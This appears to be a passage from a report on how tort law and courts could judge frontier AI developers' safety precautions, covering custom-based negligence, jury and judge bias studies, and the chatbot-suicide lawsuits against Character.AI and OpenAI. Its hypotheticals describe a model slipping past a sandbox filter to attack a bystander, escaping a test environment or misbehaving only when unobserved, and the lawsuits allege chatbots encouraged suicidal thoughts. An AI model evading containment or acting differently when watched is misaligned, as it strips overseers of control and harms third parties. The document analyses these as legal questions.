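Washington's legislature tried to restore the profession's authority in 1975. Its statute required a malpractice plaintiff to prove that the doctor had fallen short of the skill, care and learning "possessed" by others in the profession, where an earlier draft had said "practiced". In *Gates v. Jensen* (1979), another glaucoma case, the state's Supreme Court relied on that one-word change to hold that *Helling* had survived, since doctors may possess knowledge that they do not use. LexPlug's *Gates v. Jensen Case Brief* summarises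 the rule as allowing a doctor to be found negligent for omitting a simple, risk-free test that the profession did not customarily give. The patient's case was stronger than Helling's because she was severely nearsighted, which raised her risk, and her doctor had already found a borderline pressure. A 1976 statute sets the standard as what a "reasonably prudent" health care provider would do, so a court can still reject the custom.

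The ruling seems to have changed medical practice less than either side expected. Jerry Wiley, a law professor, surveyed ophthalmologists for "The Impact of Judicial Decisions on Professional Conduct", an article from the early 1980s, and found that many had routinely tested younger patients before *Helling*. The experts may have been right that the profession did not require the test, but they may still have given the court an inaccurate account of what doctors did. If so, *Helling* was closer to *The T.J. Hooper* than the court realised.

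### Letting the profession decide

Most American courts would have ruled for Carey. In an ordinary malpractice case, the profession's custom sets the standard. The patient needs an expert to testify that the doctor departed from it, and a doctor who followed it usually wins. Courts defer to custom mainly because judges and jurors lack the training to second-guess a medical decision. But this deference has weakened. Philip Peters, in "The Quiet Demise of Deference to Custom" (2000), counted about a dozen states that had expressly rejected it.

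English law protects doctors even when their profession is divided. In *Bolam v. Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a hospital gave a patient electroconvulsive therapy without a muscle-relaxing drug, and he suffered fractures during the treatment. Some doctors used the drug and others thought it too risky. The judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts, even if other doctors disagree. The jury found for the hospital.

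The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, added a condition in *Bolitho v. City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997). The expert opinion must withstand logical analysis, meaning that the experts have weighed the risks against the benefits and reached a defensible conclusion. The judges expected expert opinion to fail this test only rarely, and it passed in *Bolitho*. As an example from outside medicine, they cited a case from Hong Kong, where lawyers handling property purchases handed over their clients' money before receiving the documents, trusting the seller's lawyer. After a seller's lawyer ran off with the money, an appeal court in London held this almost universal practice negligent because the danger was obvious and easy to avoid.

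Carey would probably have won under *Bolitho*. His profession started testing at 40 because the disease becomes much more common with age, and that reason seems at least defensible given the numbers above.

### When five companies are the profession

Suppose five developers test how well their models can carry out cyberattacks. Four rely on software filters to keep the models off the internet, while the fifth uses computers with no outside connection. A model gets past one developer's filter and damages a stranger's systems.

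If courts treated AI developers like doctors, the company would win by showing that its filter was as good as those of the other three companies. Under *Bolam*, it would need only a few respected engineers to testify that filtering is a responsible method. *Bolitho* would let the judge ask those engineers whether they had compared the danger of an escape with the cost of disconnecting the machines. Answering that most companies use filters would not be enough. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, the stranger could point to the fifth company and argue that the other four were too lax.

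If all five companies used filters, the stranger would need a court willing to go as far as *Helling*. The court would have to estimate what disconnection would have cost and how much it would have helped, without any company's experience to go on, and it could easily repeat Hunter's mistake. For example, a court might require developers to screen their users for people trying to build biological weapons. If one user in a million has that aim and the screen wrongly flags one in a thousand, developers will turn away about a thousand innocent users for every dangerous one. A trial after an attack would focus on the dangerous user, so the court could overlook the innocent ones.

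Deference to common practice makes less sense for frontier AI than for medicine. Hundreds of thousands of doctors have built up long records of which treatments work, while the handful of competing frontier developers have no such record and may share a practice simply because it delays none of them. The people their models might harm also have no say in it. Richard Epstein, in "The Path to *The T.J. Hooper*" (1992), argued that custom deserves respect where the people at risk can bargain over precautions, as barge owners could when they hired a tug, but not where they are strangers. By that argument, Hand should have respected custom in *The T.J. Hooper*, but a court need not do so when an AI model attacks a bystander's computers.

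Independent experts may be hard to find. Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), points out that former employees of the frontier developers founded, and largely staff, many of the leading organisations that test models from outside. Some probably still hold shares in their old employers, and the organisations need the developers' permission to study the models. In an AI case, the "responsible body" of opinion under *Bolam* might consist mainly of people with ties to the defendant or its competitors.

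OpenAI replied to California's lawsuit that every major AI laboratory has identified the same problem. That reply would help OpenAI most in a court that defers to the industry. A court following Hand would want to know what the other laboratories had done about the problem. It would also have to decide, as Coxe and Hand did with the radios, what counts as the custom, whether the safeguards that developers promise in their protocols or those their engineers use from day to day.

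Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures turn something like Hand's reasoning into a statute. A developer that causes a catastrophe would face extra damages or penalties if it had left out a concrete precaution that at least one comparable developer used and that might plausibly have prevented the harm. Its directors and officers could be personally liable. The statute would spare courts much of the argument over custom and give every developer a strong reason to watch for its competitors' improvements. It would not cover precautions that every developer had neglected, and a company might hesitate to publish a new safeguard if that made its partners or investors liable for lacking it.

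### Ramakrishnan's case for negligence

Most legal scholars who write about AI have preferred other kinds of liability to negligence, such as strict liability and products liability. Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm its model causes however careful it was. Products liability covers defective goods. Ramakrishnan, who teaches law at Yale, argues that negligence should be the main rule, partly because it covers more of what developers do. Products liability may not apply when a model causes harm before it is sold, as in the Hugging Face intrusion, or after it is stolen. Negligence law's duty to take reasonable care applies in both situations.

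His other main argument concerns benefits that the developer cannot charge for. Suppose a user asks what dose of a common medicine is safe. The answer helps almost everyone who asks, but a few people may use it to harm themselves. A developer that had to pay for every such injury would train its model to refuse too often. Under a negligence rule, it would pay only if giving the answer was unjustified.

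Ramakrishnan also thinks negligence works better when a disaster would bankrupt the developer. In one of his examples, a company with $5 billion in assets could cause $200 billion in damage and can choose among three safety programmes. The last two columns of the table show what each programme would cost the company, including the damages it can expect to pay.

| Programme | Price | Remaining risk | Total cost if liable for any harm | Total cost if a court finds it careful |
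|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $10 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $50 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $200 million |

Under strict liability the company chooses the basic programme, which costs it $60 million. Under negligence it would switch to the advanced programme if it expected a court to accept that as reasonable care, because it would then spend only $50 million. But a court using the Hand formula should demand the comprehensive programme, which costs another $150 million and prevents $800 million in expected damage. The company then does best to buy the basic programme and risk bankruptcy. Ramakrishnan writes that negligence gives the company a significant incentive to adopt either of the better programmes, but on his figures the company would never save money by choosing the comprehensive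 one.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability, objects that courts deciding negligence consider only whether a precaution was missing. If a model does something dangerous that nobody knew how to predict or prevent, no precaution was missing, and the victim gets nothing. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model despite a large remaining risk can itself be careless. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court took this approach to medicines in *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), holding that a company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too dangerous for anyone to take. Ramakrishnan also found no AI developer that had defended a lawsuit over its model's dangerous behaviour by calling that behaviour unforeseeable. The developers in these lawsuits all claimed to have taken reasonable precautions.

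This is a good answer when there were signs of danger before release, but a weaker one when nobody looked for them. That leads to a more serious objection, which Ramakrishnan raises himself. A developer's records of its risk investigations can be used against it, as they could have been under SB 1047, and in a negligence suit they may also support punitive damages. Fear of lawsuits may therefore discourage developers from looking for dangers in their models or disclosing what they find. Strict liability would only partly solve this, since evidence of recklessness would still lead to larger awards. The problem is worse for AI than for most products because society depends on developers to discover the risks.

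Ramakrishnan considers extra damages against companies that fail to investigate or to hire independent evaluators, but doubts that any change in liability would be enough. He concludes that government officials or independent private experts need legal power to check developers' work before harm occurs. Like van der Merwe and colleagues, he would keep negligence suits as a backstop to regulation.

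## Experiments on how judges and jurors handle technical evidence

A court that rejects an industry's practice, as Washington's did in *Helling*, needs another source of information about the risk, usually an expert witness paid by one of the parties. Since the 1990s, psychologists and law professors have run surveys and experiments on how well judges screen such experts and jurors evaluate them. A few researchers have put similar questions to judges who work inside agencies.

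### Which experts a jury may hear

For most of the twentieth century, American courts admitted a scientific technique if specialists in the field generally accepted it. The Supreme Court replaced that test for federal courts in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a suit over birth defects in two children whose mothers had taken an anti-nausea drug. Trial judges now had to examine an expert's reasoning for themselves. The Manhattan Institute, a New York think tank, lists the matters the Court told them to consider:

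- whether anyone can test the theory or has done so, and whether it is falsifiable, meaning that some observation could prove it wrong;
- whether other scientists have reviewed it;
- how often the technique gives a wrong answer, and whether any standards control its use;
- whether the scientific community generally accepts it.

The Court called this a flexible inquiry into methods rather than conclusions. *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) extended the judge's duty to testimony from engineers and other technical experts, a group that would include most people who test AI models.

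Many AI safety experts would have trouble meeting the criteria judges use to screen expert testimony. A plaintiff's expert might testify that a better test would have revealed a model's ability to carry out a cyberattack. If she has tried the test on only a dozen models, nobody knows how often it wrongly clears a dangerous one, and the field may have no agreed method to compare it with. A strict judge could exclude both her and the developer's expert for these reasons. That would hurt the plaintiff more, because the plaintiff has the burden of proof and, without an expert, can seldom show what a careful developer would have done. Strict screening in a young field therefore tends to favour defendants.

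Courts screened expert evidence more strictly after *Daubert*. Janet Raloff reported in *Science News* that the researcher Lloyd Dixon reviewed federal civil cases and found about 20 challenges to experts a year in the early 1980s and nearly 150 a year in the late 1990s, while the number of cases grew by only 30 percent. In surveys by the Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency, 75 percent of judges in 1991 said they had admitted all the expert evidence in their latest civil trial, compared with 59 percent in 1998.

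Other judges still let almost any expert testify. Arnold & Porter's *Amended Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (2023) quotes a federal appeals court's complaint that some trial courts were "opening the gate indiscriminately". An amendment that took effect in December 2023 tightened Rule 702, the written rule on expert testimony. Under the text that the Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces reproduces, whoever offers an expert must show the judge that each of four things is more likely than not: the testimony will help the jury, it rests on sufficient facts or data, its methods are reliable, and the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case. The Federalist Society's *A Brief Guide to the 2023 Amendments* relays one explanation for the earlier laxity, that *Daubert* mentioned the standard of proof only in a footnote.

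Rule 702 does not bind state courts, so it will not govern California's suit against OpenAI. But in *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012), the California Supreme Court gave the state's judges a similar duty to exclude speculative expert testimony.

The federal courts have since begun to address AI, but mainly as a source of evidence. In August 2025 they published for comment a draft Rule 707, which would apply Rule 702's requirements to machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert, such as a program's reconstruction of a car crash. The rule would not help a judge decide whether a developer had tested its model properly.

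### Spotting a flawed study

The *Daubert* standard relies on judges understanding its criteria. *Asking the gatekeepers* (Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues, 2001) surveyed a representative sample of 400 state judges to test this. Most supported the gatekeeping role, but only about 5 percent showed a clear understanding of falsifiability and 4 percent of error rates. The judges gave the most weight to general acceptance, the older test.

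A developer's claim that its AI model gives novices no useful help in making a biological weapon is falsifiable, because researchers can compare how novices perform parts of the work with and without the model. A claim that the model would misbehave only if it were certain nobody was watching is much harder to test. A judge who misses this difference may rely instead on what most specialists accept, and in frontier AI many specialists have worked for the developers.

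The survey may understate judges' ability in court, because explaining a concept to an interviewer is harder than recognising a mistake that the opposing lawyer has pointed out. Kovera and McAuliff's *The effects of peer review and evidence quality on judge evaluations* (2000) came closer to the real task by asking Florida judges whether they would admit a psychologist's research in a sexual harassment case. Some judges read about a sound study and others about a flawed one. The flaws included a missing control group and a confound, which is a second difference between the groups that could explain the result.

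Only 17 percent of the judges would have admitted the expert's research, and neither its soundness nor its publication in a peer-reviewed journal affected their decisions. Scientific training helped somewhat. Trained judges rated the sound study higher than untrained judges did, and the confounded study lower.

Jurors have similar difficulties. In *Can Jurors Recognize Missing Control Groups, Confounds, and Experimenter Bias* (2008), McAuliff, Kovera and Nunez gave 248 people eligible for jury service a summary of a trial in which an expert described a study. Participants rated the study lower when it had no control group, but not when it had a confound or experimenter bias, where a researcher's expectations may have influenced the result. Even the missing control group did not change their verdicts.

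A developer's safety tests can have the same faults. The developer might compare a new model that has a safeguard with an older model that has none, and credit the safeguard with an improvement that came from the new model's training. Or the model's responses might be graded by the developer's own staff, who know which answers would delay a release. An opposing expert would probably point out such faults at a real trial. The participants in these two experiments only read summaries, so the results do not show how much an opposing expert would have helped.

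### Judging a precaution after the flood

A court hearing a negligence case already knows the outcome when it judges a precaution, and this knowledge can bias its judgment in two ways. *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* distinguishes hindsight bias, which makes a bad outcome seem more predictable than it was, from outcome bias, which leads people to assume that whoever caused an accident was careless.

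Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested the problem on 76 Stanford undergraduates. Each student spent about half an hour with an audio tape and slides about a city with a new drawbridge. Ice or debris could catch under the bridge in winter and cause a flood, unless the city paid an operator $100,000 a year to watch the river and raise the bridge. The students had to estimate the yearly probability of a preventable flood. A flood would do $1 million of damage, so by the Hand formula the city should hire the operator if that probability exceeded 10 percent.

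One group acted as a city planning committee deciding whether to hire the operator. The others acted as jurors. They heard nearly identical testimony from the same actors, but also learned that the city had not hired an operator and that a flood had damaged a bakery. The judge also warned half the jurors that hindsight is always 20/20 and asked them to think of other ways events could have turned out.

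| Group | Would require the operator |
|---|---|
| Planning committee, before any flood | 6 of 25 (24%) |
| Jurors, after the flood | 15 of 26 (58%) |
| Jurors, after the flood, with the judge's warning | 14 of 25 (56%) |

Most of the jurors found the city negligent for a decision that three-quarters of the committee members would have made. The warning, which only asked jurors to think about other possible outcomes, had no detectable effect. In earlier experiments that had reduced the bias, participants had to state reasons why things might have gone differently.

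Unlike real jurors, the students decided without deliberating. Kamin and Rachlinski also left out the usual instruction that the plaintiff has the burden of proof, so that the hearing and the trial would match. They acknowledge that this may have enlarged the gap. Students who reached the same decision gave similar probabilities whether or not they knew about the flood. Some may have decided first and then picked a number above or below 10 percent to fit, whereas under the Hand formula the decision is supposed to follow from the probability.

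The experiment does not prove that the jurors, rather than the committee, were wrong. As Kamin and Rachlinski note, people may underestimate dangers that have not yet happened. But the testimony seems to favour the committee. The river had reached dangerous levels in only five of the previous 60 years, or about 8 percent, and something would normally also have had to block the bridge for a flood to occur. Frontier developers have no 60-year record, so a regulator that approves their safeguards in advance could easily make the opposite mistake and dismiss the risk of a disaster because it has never seen one.

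An accident can also be legitimate evidence of how large the risk was. The law review article *Hindsight Evidence* criticizes courts for having no consistent approach to using outcomes in this way. Suppose one expert puts the yearly chance that a model will escape from its test environment at 1 percent, another puts it at 0.1 percent, and a judge finds them equally credible. If a model escapes in the first year, the higher estimate becomes ten times as credible as the lower one, with a probability of about 91 percent. The judge would also have to count the years and developers with no escape, which seldom come to court. The escape may help a court decide which expert understands the risk better, but it does not show that the developer should have known, because the developer did not have this evidence when it chose its safeguards.

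### Judges inside agencies

Moving a dispute to an agency may not remove these errors. Administrative law judges hear cases inside agencies, on matters such as disability benefits, professional licences and health-code violations. They usually specialise, and superiors or courts review their work more often than appeals courts review the work of ordinary trial judges. In *The "Hidden Judiciary"*, Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2009) thought specialisation and more frequent review might make these judges more careful than ordinary judges, and gave questionnaires to 39 of them at a New York City conference and 103 at a national one.

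The questionnaires began with three puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but most people say ten. The administrative law judges averaged 1.33 correct answers out of three, about the same as Florida trial judges, who had averaged 1.23. MIT students averaged 2.18.

The judges at the national conference also chose damages for a worker whose manager had racially abused and then fired her. The worker mentioned a similar case from a television court show. Half the judges read that the claimant on the show had won $415,300, a legally irrelevant figure. Their median award was $50,000, compared with $6,250 among judges who saw no figure. Asking judges to explain their awards, and telling them that someone would review them, did not noticeably weaken the effect.

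In a case given to the New York judges, a shop guard had detained a Black teenager on suspicion of stealing a video game. When the boy turned out not to have the game, 64 percent of the judges found that the shop had discriminated against him, compared with 29 percent when he did have it. The guard did not know whether the boy had the game when he detained him. Guthrie and colleagues admit, however, that a stolen game could reasonably make the boy a less believable witness. Only 39 judges answered. The more experienced ones seemed less influenced by the outcome, but the difference could have been due to chance.

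The judges were better at disregarding a photograph of rats in a restaurant kitchen. Those who had ruled it inadmissible did not impose significantly higher fines than judges who had never heard of it. Many of the judges handled similar cases, so familiarity may have helped. The other scenarios seldom matched the judges' specialities, which makes the study a weak test of expertise.

The study also tests the wrong people for some purposes, because most administrative law judges are lawyers. At an AI agency, engineers would probably write the standards and examine the models, and an administrative law judge would step in only if a developer disputed the result. The MIT scores might mean that technical people check their intuitions more, but they may only reflect whom MIT admits. Administrative law judges who scored high on the puzzles were nearly as prone to most of the other errors as those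 who scored low.

### Teaching economics to antitrust judges

Antitrust cases show more clearly what training can do, because judges often have to choose between rival statistical analyses. In an American Bar Association survey of 42 antitrust economists, only 24 percent thought that judges usually understood the economics. Baye and Wright (2011), in *Is Antitrust Too Complicated for Generalist Judges?*, examined 714 antitrust decisions from 1996 to 2006. They classified a case as complex if the decision contained at least one of 14 terms, such as "regression" or "expert report", and treated an appeal as a sign that a party thought the judge had made a mistake.

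Parties appealed 50 percent of the complex decisions and 26 percent of the simple ones. The gap was about 11 percentage points after controlling for case type, plaintiff, region and year. Some of the judges had taken a basic economics course at George Mason University, typically lasting two and a half weeks. In simple cases, parties appealed these judges' decisions about 11 percentage points less often than those of untrained judges, though the evidence for this was statistically weak. The course made no detectable difference in complex cases, nor did experience with earlier antitrust cases.

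Appeals are an imperfect measure of error. Companies appeal more when more money is at stake, as it often is in complex cases. Judges also chose whether to take the course, so it may have attracted those who were already more careful. Baye and Wright found the same pattern after allowing for the judges' political party and postgraduate degrees, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

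The sample includes 73 decisions by administrative law judges, nearly all from the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law. Parties appealed 92 percent of the decisions in the commission's internal cases. Those appeals go to the commissioners, who also decide which cases to bring. Baye and Wright cite the lawyer Douglas Melamed's count of 16 such cases between 1983 and 2008, in which the commissioners upheld all 12 rulings against companies and reversed all four in a company's favour. The commissioners may have been right each time, but a company could reasonably doubt that it had an independent judge. The concern is bias against companies, the reverse of capture by industry, and an AI agency that both accused developers and judged them would raise the same concern.

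### From floods and mergers to frontier models

None of these studies asked anyone to judge a frontier developer's safety measures. The flood experiment supplied two of the three numbers in the Hand formula, while in a frontier case the parties would dispute all three. In the studies of flawed research, the experimenters had planted the flaws, so they knew the correct answers. There is no comparable way to check a judge's decision about how much catastrophic risk is acceptable.

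A trial over a catastrophe would also last weeks, and both sides could afford lawyers to attack each other's experts. That might expose a confound that a reader of a short summary would miss, or it might lead jurors to choose the more likeable expert. A closer comparison of courts and regulators would give the same safety protocol and test results to agency engineers, judges and jurors, and tell some of them that an accident had followed. It still would not measure regulatory capture, because the participants would have no prospect of a later job with the developer.

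### Outside help for the court

Federal judges can appoint their own expert, whom both sides may question, but they rarely do. None of the judges in Baye and Wright's 714 cases used one. Joe Cecil and Thomas Willging of the Federal Judicial Center found in "Court-Appointed Experts" (1993) that only about a fifth of the federal judges they surveyed had ever appointed one. Many judges thought such appointments should be reserved for exceptional cases, or realised too late that they needed help. When they did appoint an expert, the outcome nearly always agreed with the expert's advice, so the choice of expert may come close to deciding the case.

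The best-known court-appointed scientific panel examined silicone breast implants. Judge Sam Pointer, who was managing thousands of lawsuits claiming that the implants caused disease, appointed four scientists in 1996. They reported two years later that the evidence did not support a link. A similar panel on AI would need members with no ties to any developer, and if it also took two years, the models it assessed might no longer be in use.

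A judge can instead appoint a special master, an outsider who takes on part of the court's work, such as sorting through disputed documents. This is rarer still: a Federal Judicial Center study from around 2000 found that it happened in roughly two of every 1,000 federal civil cases. The law limits how much a master may decide. One judge asked the law professor Lawrence Lessig to resolve the main issues in a dispute over Microsoft's bundling of its web browser with Windows. An appeals court stopped him in 1998 because deciding those issues was the judge's job.

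Technical tutorials take less time than training courses. The parties or their experts explain the technology to the judge before the argument begins, as they often do in patent cases. In 2018 Judge William Alsup held one on climate science in a suit by two Californian cities against oil companies. He then dismissed the suit because he thought the problem belonged to the other branches of government. More than two weeks of economics training made no visible difference in complex antitrust cases, so a day's tutorial is unlikely to equip a judge to choose between two methods of testing a model. It could still help with simpler matters, such as what a test environment is and how a model might escape from one.

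The most ambitious remedy is a specialised court. Congress created the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit in 1982 and gave it nearly all patent appeals. In a 2001 study, Kimberly Moore found that the court rejected trial judges' readings of patents in about a third of the cases it reviewed, and that its judges with technical backgrounds reversed at about the same rate as those without. A reversal shows only that the higher court disagreed, so the one-third rate may reflect vague patents as much as trial judges' ignorance.

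Specialisation also seems to have changed who won. According to the economist Nancy Gallini's "The Economics of Patents" (2002), appeals courts upheld 62 percent of rulings in favour of patent holders between 1953 and 1978, and the Federal Circuit upheld 90 percent between 1982 and 1990. The older courts may have been too hostile to patents. But a single court's view can shift the law for a whole industry, which makes that court a better target for influence than dozens of general courts. A specialist court also needs a steady supply of cases to build expertise. The Federal Circuit hears hundreds of patent appeals a year, while a court for frontier AI safety might wait years between serious cases.

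## The lawsuits over chatbots and suicide

Dozens of families have sued AI companies over chatbots since October 2024, many of them over a suicide. In the two best-known cases, *Garcia v. Character Technologies* and *Raine v. OpenAI*, parents claimed that a company's safeguards were too weak to protect their child. By December 2026, there was no reported verdict in either case or in any similar suit against a chatbot company.

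### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Character.AI is an app where users talk to invented characters. Sewell Setzer III, a boy in Florida, started using it shortly after he turned 14 in April 2023, and died by suicide in February 2024. In October 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google, which had licensed the company's technology and rehired the founders.

Garcia alleged that her son had become dependent on a character based on *Game of Thrones*. Duffy (2026) reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that she claimed the company had no proper safeguards against such a relationship and did not respond adequately when he wrote about harming himself. She said the missing measures included age checks and a way to report problems. She sued for negligence, wrongful death and strict product liability, among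 other claims.

George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) quotes the company's three main defences: that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, barred the suit; that product liability law does not cover a service or intangible ideas; and that Garcia had not identified any legal duty the company owed.

According to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025), Judge Anne Conway let most of the case continue on May 21, 2025. She dismissed only the claim that the defendants had intentionally caused emotional distress. She was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so she decided that a jury could consider whether Character.AI's safeguards were inadequate, without deciding that question herself.

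Garcia's suit never reached a jury. In January 2026, ten months before the planned trial, the defendants agreed to settle it and four others without disclosing the terms. Character.AI had already stopped users under 18 from holding open-ended conversations with its characters in autumn 2025. Garcia's suit probably contributed to that change, but press coverage and pressure from legislators may have too. California passed a law on companion chatbots that same autumn.

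### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) lists seven claims and demands a jury trial. Four of them concern the design of ChatGPT and the lack of warnings, with one strict liability claim and one negligence claim for each issue.

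The Raines allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts, and that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm without ending the conversation or alerting anyone. The *Raine v. OpenAI First Amended Complaint* adds the allegation that OpenAI twice loosened its instructions to the model about suicide in the year before he died.

According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), the family claims that OpenAI had technology to block users who asked for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. If so, the precaution was available and affordable, like the radios in *The T.J. Hooper*.

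Cutting off conversations about suicide might still have been the wrong precaution, because the user may be a novelist or a worried friend, and cutting off a person in crisis could make things worse. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 percent of its 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, have conversations showing explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. A rule that alerted a parent or the police each time would affect all of them, though most would not have gone on to attempt suicide. A jury could overlook the people who would not have, as Justice Hunter overlooked the healthy patients in *Helling*.

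OpenAI denies the allegations. In a court filing quoted by Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, it said that if anything caused Adam's death, it was his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. It also said that the chatbot had urged him more than 100 times to seek help. But on the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged in a blog post that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. A jury would probably want to know when the company learned this and whether its tests had included such conversations.

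In February 2026, San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) combined *Raine* with 11 other suits and paused all 12 until a new judge took over. OpenAI supported combining the cases, and the Raines opposed it. According to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), the group had grown to 33 suits by December, and the parties were still arguing over whether ChatGPT is a product.

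| Case | Death | Suit filed | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Garcia* | February 2024 | October 2024 | Settled in January 2026, about 22 months after the death |
| *Raine* | April 2025 | August 2025 | No reported ruling on the claims or trial date after nearly 20 months |
| Adams and Soelberg (murder and suicide) | August 2025 | December 2025 | Separate suits pending in state and federal court |
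| Tumbler Ridge (school shooting) | February 2026 | 2026 | OpenAI's motion to dismiss 41 suits pending |

### Is a chatbot a product?

Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that in *Garcia*, Conway treated Character.AI as a product only so far as the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Her ruling does not bind the California judges hearing the ChatGPT cases, and earlier rulings there conflict. The National Law Review contrasts two decisions from 2023. One found that Facebook was more like a service than a product, while in the other a federal judge examined each feature of several social media platforms separately.

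Whether ChatGPT is a product could determine who has to prove that the safeguards were adequate. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a California plaintiff can prove that a product's design is defective by showing that it was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Alternatively, the plaintiff can show that the design caused the injury, and the manufacturer must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. In an ordinary negligence case, the Raines would have to prove that OpenAI took too little care. If ChatGPT is a product, OpenAI might have to defend its design, and uncertainty about the evidence would then hurt the company.

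If ChatGPT is a service and not a product, the families could lose on strict liability and also on negligence, which seems the obvious alternative. The judge in the Facebook case used the same distinction to dismiss a claim of negligent design.

Some families have tried to avoid arguing over reasonable care by relying on a California law that makes it a crime to deliberately aid or encourage suicide, since breaking a safety statute can itself establish negligence. Four of the first eight suits do this, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Proving that a company acted deliberately is difficult, because a company that releases a chatbot seldom intends any particular conversation.

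### Is its output protected speech?

American courts have usually rejected claims that a song, film or game led someone to suicide. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), for example, a California appeals court ruled against the parents of a young man who killed himself after listening to Ozzy Osbourne. Character.AI relied on such cases. Unlike a song, a chatbot writes its answers for one user and can respond to what that user tells it.

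Conway wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output is speech "at this stage". As Middle Tennessee State University notes, she did accept that the company could assert its users' right to receive that output. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) criticised the ruling. The law professor Eric Goldman warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early victories like this one may give plaintiffs false hope.

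Judges in the social media cases have avoided the problem by separating a platform's design from its content. A Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a minor, and in June 2026 the judge upheld the verdict because there was evidence that Instagram's design features had harmed her regardless of what was posted there. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* (2026) predicts that plaintiffs will use the same approach against AI companies. The distinction is harder to apply to chatbots, because an age check is clearly part of the design, but a safeguard that stops a chatbot from romanticising death controls what the chatbot writes. An appeals court could let juries judge age checks but not safeguards that control a chatbot's words.

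### Would the safeguard have worked?

A plaintiff who proves that a safeguard was missing must still show that its absence caused the death. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as a person's own deliberate act, which breaks the chain of causation. They make exceptions, such as when the person was in a hospital's care. OpenAI's misuse defence draws on this tradition. The company can also argue that Adam would have found encouragement elsewhere, or would have ignored a hotline number again.

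Suppose ten users of a chatbot would die without a certain safeguard and seven would die with it. Under the Hand formula, saving three lives may easily justify the safeguard's cost. But each of the ten families can show only a 30 percent chance that the safeguard would have saved their relative. The law requires more than 50 percent, so every family loses unless it has evidence that its own case was different. If the safeguard would have saved six of the ten, all ten families could win, including the four whose relatives would have died anyway. A court that decides case by case can leave a worthwhile precaution unenforced, whereas a regulator could require it based on the overall figures.

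Chat logs may help with this. They record what a user wrote and how the chatbot replied, often over months, so an expert can identify when a safeguard should have acted and how the user had responded to earlier warnings. Few injury cases have such a detailed record. But no judge or jury has yet decided what a chatbot plaintiff must show, because Conway needed only to find the connection plausible.

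### What discovery has brought out

Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, warns that discovery may extend to design decisions and internal testing even when the defendant eventually wins. Lee's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026) reports that a judge in a copyright case ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million ChatGPT logs with users' identities removed.

The chatbot suits have made little of this evidence public. *Garcia* ended before trial, where lawyers would have shown documents in open court, and the February order stopped the parties in the ChatGPT cases from filing discovery motions while they waited for a new judge. The conversations quoted in the Raines' complaint came from their son's ChatGPT account. Garcia (2025) told a Senate hearing that Character.AI had refused to let her see some of her son's last messages, which it called trade secrets.

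The chatbot lawsuits may eventually reveal internal company research, as the social media litigation did. In November 2025 Reuters reported on court filings that described an unpublished Meta study from 2020. According to the filings, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, and Meta ended the project. The company said the study's method was flawed. No regulator had published the study, and the public learned of it about five years later through lawsuits that began for other reasons. An agency with the power to inspect could have asked for such research at the time, though it might have kept the results confidential.

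### How companies can influence the courts

In "Why the 'Haves' Come Out Ahead" (1974), the law professor Marc Galanter explained how frequent litigants gain an advantage. Someone who goes to court once cares mainly about the result of that case, while a company that expects hundreds of similar suits also cares about the legal rule it sets. The company can settle the cases most likely to produce a bad precedent and fight the ones it expects to win, so the published decisions gradually come to favour it, even if every judge is honest.

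YouTube settled one of the next social media test cases in June 2026, a month before trial and two weeks after the judge upheld the first verdict. Patton (2026), in *YouTube Settles Bellwether Social Media Harm Suit Ahead of California Trial*, reports that the terms are confidential. *Garcia* fits the theory less well. The defendants had already lost the ruling on speech and products and had no automatic right to appeal it immediately. By settling, they gave up the chance to overturn it but avoided a jury's decision on their safeguards.

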